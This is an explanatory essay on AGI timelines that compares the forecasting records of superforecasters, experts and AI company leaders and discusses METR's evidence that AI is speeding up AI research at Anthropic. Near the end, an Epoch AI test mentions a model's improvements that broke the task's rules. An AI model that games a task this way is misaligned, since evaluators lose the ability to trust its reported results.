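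A critic who also doubts that language models lead to AGI has challenged the last premise, about how fast a new approach can mature. In 2018, today's kind of language model was little more than a paper or two. Seven years later, language models were passing doctoral exams and solving olympiad problems, and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them. The next approach would start with far more computing power and better software, and it might already exist in a paper that few people have read.

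The sceptic replied that other ideas took much longer. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was invented about four decades before its breakthrough in image recognition. Each side can find a precedent by choosing when to start counting, so history doesn't justify confidence either way about whether a new approach would take seven years. The critic would have accepted an estimate below 20 percent and objected only to one below 0.1 percent.

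So small a number is very hard to defend. Someone who gives present methods a 2 percent chance of ever producing AGI, and a 10 percent chance of doing so before 2033 if they can, is already at 0.2 percent before counting any new approach. To stay under 0.1 percent, a forecaster must be almost certain about the limits of language models and also about the pace of future discoveries. The same sceptic argued that nobody can predict the content of new science, which is a good reason to distrust every forecast, including a confident "no". (Critics add that even a small chance may justify preparing, but that doesn't make AGI any more likely.)

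Failed predictions give the sceptics a simpler argument. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. Five is a small sample, though, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. A missed deadline also doesn't mean the event is far away, since every prediction of powered flight failed until the Wright brothers flew.

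### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but over decades. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish what AI can do from how widely it is used. Even with better models, a company may have to reorganise its work before it benefits from a new tool, and hospitals, banks and courts need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

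Programming, where people have adopted AI fastest, provides some support. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October 2026 study in which AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team finishes its work only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. People could remove the remaining limit by trusting AI to do the reviewing, but such trust usually takes years of experience to build.

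Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment or explosive economic growth within three years. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because a capability can exist long before it is widely used.

Slow adoption could delay the capability itself. Much of what makes someone good at a job isn't written down, and an AI may have to learn it by doing the work, making mistakes and being corrected. Where mistakes could do serious harm, employers will allow this only gradually, as they did with self-driving cars. A developer can simulate a game or check a proof millions of times in a day, but it can't speed up a two-year building project to find out whether the AI managed it well. If AGI requires that kind of experience in most professions, three years is very little time. But the delay could be short if skills learned in mathematics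 and programming carry over to other work, or if a few willing employers can give one model enough experience, since the developer could then copy that model everywhere.

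## Which group has forecast AI progress better

Nobody has a track record on AGI itself because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no AGI forecasts have resolved. People can check only smaller forecasts, about test scores, company revenue and particular achievements. Since 2021 most groups have underestimated progress on these, though some were much further off than others.

### The 2022 tournament against events

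The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened. By the time of writing, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result on each test.

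| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2022 the experts expected AI to win math olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did it in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores a year later.

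The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four, so they are not independent evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3, whereas if they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence.

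The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

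Superforecasters did better than AI experts in another pair of contests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he ran a second contest for 2023. The forecasters guessed too low both times, but AI experts guessed lower still, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Experts did better in the tournament, but many of them specialised in threats to human survival, so they may have followed AI's progress with more alarm than an ordinary machine-learning researcher.

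Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected progress to be faster than it was. Open Philanthropy cites this analysis in its own study of the site.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Todd scored his own forecasts and those of several groups against about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

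Todd is not a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious suits that view. But he also reports his own failures. Of the five formal forecasts he reviews, two fell outside the range he had given, both because he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

A separate survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The table combines their answers with Todd's figures and the LEAP forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. "Annualised" revenue is the current rate of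 sales projected over a full year.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | AI Digest respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Median LEAP expert | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
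| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most LEAP panelists | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most LEAP panelists | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

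The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Todd expected a lower score than they did, for a date a year later, even though he made his forecast in August 2025, when much of that year's progress was already public. He was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. On this benchmark, people who followed AI closely and expected a lot from it did far better than a panel chosen for general expertise or forecasting skill.

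The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33 percent. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one. Progress that was expected to take five years happened within weeks, but luck on two problems would have changed the score by 13 points.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts underestimated progress. He couldn't tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected scores linearly rather than exponentially. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months reaches 32 percent in two years. A linear forecast based on the first six months would add two points every six months and reach only 10 percent.

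Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who agreed with them, finds no such effect so far. But AI's abilities and AI companies' sales grew faster than most people expected.

*AI 2027* was one of the few forecasts that overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. It slightly underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be making $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

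The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. The calculation also assumes that the scenario's second half is as accurate as its first. The second half depends on AI speeding up AI research, and in February the two judged that this speed-up was behind schedule.

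### AI researchers since 2016

AI researchers' early forecasts were good. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, wrote that only the 352 experts who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey had predicted the AI revolution. They estimated when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* checked those estimates in early 2023. They implied that AI would be able to do nine of the tasks by then, and it could do ten.

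The researchers' average squared error was 0.21. Answering 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25, and choosing at random among the survey's 10, 50 and 90 percent options would have scored about 0.36. If the researchers had predicted dates 50 percent further away, their error would have been 0.26, and if they had predicted dates closer by the same proportion, it would have been 0.29. They were thus well calibrated on average, but only modestly more accurate than someone who answered 50 percent every time. The score also depends on disputed judgements, such as whether AI had mastered the computer game StarCraft.

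Respondents to the 2022 survey did worse than the 2016 group. They predicted that AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that AI had already mastered. A critic of the scoring exercise concluded that the 2016 group might have been lucky.

The largest error on record then came in mathematics. In December 2024, the researchers' median forecast for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. AI solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Someone who requires AI to work alone might not count the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided the work, but by then AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

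Hardly anyone else did better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

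### Predictions that came too early

The best-known failed forecasts overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Hinton was predicting what AI would be able to do, while the Ledger judges his forecast by how many radiologists have work. But his advice only made sense if AI could take over most of the job, and it still couldn't by 2021.

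The other forecasts counted as misses were hedged. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Calling Altman's forecast a miss is a little harsh, because a claim that something "may" happen is almost impossible to refute. Still, it is fair to say that agents had not changed most companies' output by the end of the year.

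Amodei was more precise. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, so by September at the latest. That didn't happen, at least outside a few companies. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast was early but right about the direction, which fits Todd's rule of thumb quite well.

The pioneers of AI expected progress decades too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, a milestone about as broad as HLMI. These pioneers had seen programs succeed at logic puzzles and simple games, and assumed that programs would soon succeed at other tasks too.

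Amodei's prediction was about one skill over half a year, and he was wrong by months. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within two decades, which has still not happened more than forty years after his deadline. A prediction of AGI by 2029 is as broad as Simon's, although it allows much less time and has far better evidence behind it.

### Why each group errs

Company leaders have a financial incentive to make bold forecasts, because investors and recruits respond to them. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* compares trusting AI executives on AGI with trusting tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. But the leaders' short-range forecasts were only somewhat too early, which weakens the comparison. They were probably this close because the leaders had seen unreleased models and knew what their companies planned to build.

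However, incentives can distort forecasts more over longer periods. If a leader promises something within six months, reporters will remember. A promise about 2029 is safer, and inside information helps less with it. How far to discount such a promise also depends on how Todd's rule extends beyond six months, and the short-range record fits two possibilities. In October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years. If leaders are late by up to a year at any range, AGI would arrive by late 2030. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could arrive as late as the end of 2035.

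Forecasters who choose to answer questions about AI tend to think it important, and this seems to have led the AI Digest respondents to overestimate how far other people shared their concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did. However, they also underestimated revenue by nearly half, whereas enthusiasm about AI would have led them to overestimate it.

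Superforecasters' errors may come from the habits that made them good forecasters. On most political questions, the safest guess is that little will change. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), by a member of Samotsvety, suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation.

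The same essay explains why a forecasting record can mislead when it covers only years in which the event didn't happen. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says zero. After 49 years without a disaster, the first has a total squared error of 49 × 0.02², or about 0.02, and the second has an error of zero. If the disaster comes in year 50, the totals become 0.98 and 1.00. The forecaster who gave the correct probability has the worse score for 49 years and then a slightly better one. Similarly, someone who has said "no AGI this year" every year since 1956 has a perfect record.

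The other common explanation for the superforecasters' results is that they knew too little about AI. Samotsvety's forecasts support this, since that group studied AI and expected far more progress. But it can't be the whole explanation, because AI systems make the same mistake. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several models forecast ordinary events about as accurately as superforecasters. Yet Alexander says that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have kept underestimating AI. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", though he adds that some experts see no anomaly.

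### From test scores to AGI

The argument for using these results to judge who is right about AGI is that the errors have a common cause. Someone who expected benchmark scores to rise slowly probably thought AI research in general was moving slowly, and would have relied on the same belief to forecast when AGI would arrive. If that belief proves wrong, their AGI forecast should change too.

In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected AGI in about 24 years, if it arrives this century. If progress is twice as fast as that expert assumed, the wait falls to 12 years, which puts AGI in 2038. For AGI to arrive by the end of 2029, progress would have to be nearly seven times as fast. The forecasting record is a good reason to think LEAP's dates are too late, but correcting them for speed alone doesn't make AGI likely within a few years.

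The opposing argument is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, mainly because he considers benchmark scores a poor measure of the distance left, so rapid gains on them are consistent with his forecast. The AI Digest survey supports this argument. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

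Both arguments can be right at once. Imagine someone at the start of 2025 who considers three possibilities:

| View | Starting probability | Chance of the test scores seen since | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise fast and AGI comes soon | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Scores rise fast but AGI comes late | 30% | 80% | 48% |
| Scores rise slowly and AGI comes late | 50% | 20% | 20% |

(Each revised figure is the starting probability times the chance of the scores under that view, divided by 0.50, the sum of those products.) The numbers are invented, but similar numbers give the same pattern. Fast progress makes near AGI more likely because it is evidence against the third view. It doesn't help decide between the first two, where most of the serious disagreement now lies.

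Separating those two requires evidence about useful work rather than tests. The best available evidence is revenue, and it favours the optimists. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose nearly fivefold in 2025, when even people who expected AGI soon were forecasting growth of two to three times. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, so AI must have become more useful faster than expected. But a large part of the money may come from a few uses, such as programming, and AI can bring in high revenue from programmers while still being poor at most other jobs. The absence of any visible effect on GDP or employment suggests that it is still poor at them, though slow adoption could also explain this.

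The 2022 tournament offers a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term dangers, including those from AI, and found correlations close to zero. This is limited evidence about who predicts AGI dates better. Most of the questions were not about AI, and the estimates were of catastrophe rather than AGI dates, so a forecaster could be right that AGI is near and still think it fairly safe.

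Daniel Kokotajlo has perhaps the best long-range record in the field. In a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, he predicted chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that his technical predictions mostly held up five years later, but that his political and cultural ones, such as a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, mostly didn't. One good essay is a small sample, and many people who made bold forecasts in 2021 are forgotten because they were wrong. Still, it shows that someone can forecast AI's abilities several years ahead, which the superforecasters' usual questions never test.

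Nardo worries that this skill will matter less from now on, because politics, the economy and possible conflict over Taiwan will increasingly decide how AI develops. If so, the people with the best record on capabilities could judge the technology correctly and still get the date of AGI wrong, because a government stopped a training run or a blockade cut off chips. Superforecasters' experience counts for more on those subjects.

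## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most forecasts of AGI extend trends from years when people did almost all AI research. If AI now makes that research faster, those trends understate how quickly AI will progress over the next few years. The groups disagree about this speed-up more than about any other question, because a strong and lasting one could bring AGI decades sooner.

Doubling the pace of progress once would bring the median LEAP expert's date for AGI forward only from 2050 to 2038. If the pace kept doubling every year, the same 24 years of work would take just over four years and end in mid-2030. The chance of AGI within a few years therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research today and whether that effect will keep growing.

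### How the loop works and where it can stall

Researchers at an AI company use its newest model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so they can test more ideas in a month than before. Some of these ideas lead to better algorithms, which produce a more capable model with the same computing power. The company uses these algorithms to train its next model, which can then do a larger share of the research.

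Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop can weaken at any stage, and AI can help a great deal without progress accelerating. Suppose AI goes through five improvements of equal size, and the first takes six months. If each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, all five take about 20 months. If each takes 10 percent longer because the easy ideas have run out, all five take almost 37 months.

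Computing power may be a bottleneck, because a company has to divide its chips among experiments, training and customers. Training time may be another, since training a large model can take months however quickly someone writes the code. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model to include the training needed before an improvement takes effect, which lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very rapid takeoff.

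The third bottleneck is research judgement, often called "taste", which is the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and notice when an approach has failed. If better choices raised the share of experiments that lead to something useful from one in ten to one in five, researchers would make twice as many discoveries with the same chips. An AI with excellent judgement could therefore ease the shortage of chips, while an AI that only writes code quickly would make it worse.

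### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The evaluator METR asks skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50 percent. The model succeeds reliably only on much shorter tasks. With β = 1, for example, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

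*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued at that pace to the end of 2029, the horizon would be about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

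METR's estimate of the doubling time is more certain than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for errors in the measurements of how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

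In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on the early part of the trend more than on recent progress, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with time above 30 minutes.

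A more serious limit is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, which makes them the easiest kind to train a model on. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but that is a much weaker result than a tenfold gain each year.

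Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same divide in other data. Progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly test programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of early WeirdML data, so it could have missed a modest acceleration there.

### One company at about twice its old pace

Time horizons measure what AI can do, but a company may still fail to turn that ability into faster research. METR studied this directly at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic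 let the team use its models for free.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Like the time horizons, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

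Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on which models are included and on the shape of the trend.

| How the data are read | Recent pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
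| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| One jump, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times after the jump |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower across all developers. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

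The last row comes from dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, who redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. A large jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by a milder acceleration, also fits the points well. This matters for forecasting because a steeper trend can continue, while a company might not repeat a jump that came from building a bigger model. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and even on this reading, progress is well above its old pace.

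Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid revealing information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely partly on the evaluators' judgement. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

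Anthropic could gain from appearing to be ahead, but its public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, its central estimate was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning threshold if AI is the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the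 risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and s the growth rate from better algorithms, so that total progress is c + s. The growth of training compute has not sped up, so all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. For the total to double, s must be multiplied by:

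2 + c/s

Algorithmic progress must now be three times as fast if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they are equally important, so progress grows with the square root of labour if the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old trend. Doubling progress then requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times, which means each researcher would do ten days of work in a day.

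Anthropic's staff have probably overstated their productivity gains before, so their informal claim that AI now makes them about 12 times as productive supports the estimate less than it seems to. When staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real figure at about 1.55, with low confidence. If staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion today, a reported 12 means about 3. Assuming compute and algorithms contribute equally, Cotra's formulas then imply that AI is still speeding up overall progress, to about 1.4 times the old rate, which is near the bottom of METR's range.

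Controlled experiments don't rely on self-reports, but they cover less of the work. Earlier in 2026, METR found that AI sped up programmers by only 4 to 20 percent, and warned that this was probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

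The pilot compares two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger than the difference it measured. However, its task had a fixed goal and a numerical score to improve, and AI helps most with this kind of work. The pilot is good evidence that new models speed up research engineering, but it provides little evidence about whether they help with choosing what to research.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

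The AI Futures Project has reacted most strongly to METR's assessment. In 2025, its two best-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later, but in 2026 they moved them earlier three times. The table shows their median dates for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for full automation of coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
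| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two main reasons for the change. Time horizons were doubling faster than expected, about every four months according to Kokotajlo instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so such a forecast depends heavily on personal judgement as well as data.

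By August the group preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder and d is the time in which the quantity u − 1 doubles, the wait is:

T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which put the date 21 months away, in May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the date would be a year later. Doubling d to ten months would delay it by 21 months, to early 2030. The date is therefore more sensitive to how fast the uplift grows than to how large it is now, and the estimate of the growth rate comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

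In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to 1.74 (2^0.8), the speedup from AI if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4. A 1.7-fold speedup from AI is five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

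The group then used several simple methods to estimate the arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research labour per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
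| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if the loop can run on software gains alone | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates but are far from independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and the filtered model depends directly on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate or METR's figure is too high, several of the dates would move later at once. But most of the simple methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late.

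The filtered model starts from the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about quantities such as the value of extra computing power. The group kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for an SAR was February 2027, three months later. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures it had first kept.

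Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which produced the earliest dates, the August version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such an acceleration by November. Filtering therefore discards at least 96 percent of the simulated futures and relies on the extreme ones that remain. An unlikely result may mean that an unlikely future has come true, but the model or the measurement could also be wrong. A reader who was 70 percent confident in the model, and who thinks a finding of 1.7 had a 20 percent chance if the model is wrong, should be only about 32 percent confident after the finding. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong in some way but have not settled on a reason.

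All the forecasters in the group expect an SAR at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they did not simply adopt the February date. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who was the most confident of them that an SAR was near, gave even odds of one by the end of 2028. The group says METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. Because the forecast moved so far in three months on one largely redacted study, it could move back just as quickly.

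### Two tests of research without people

In two tests in 2026, AI could not finish a research project by itself, which suggests that it was not yet close to replacing researchers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

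GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15 percent after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Even the remaining gain seemed to come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

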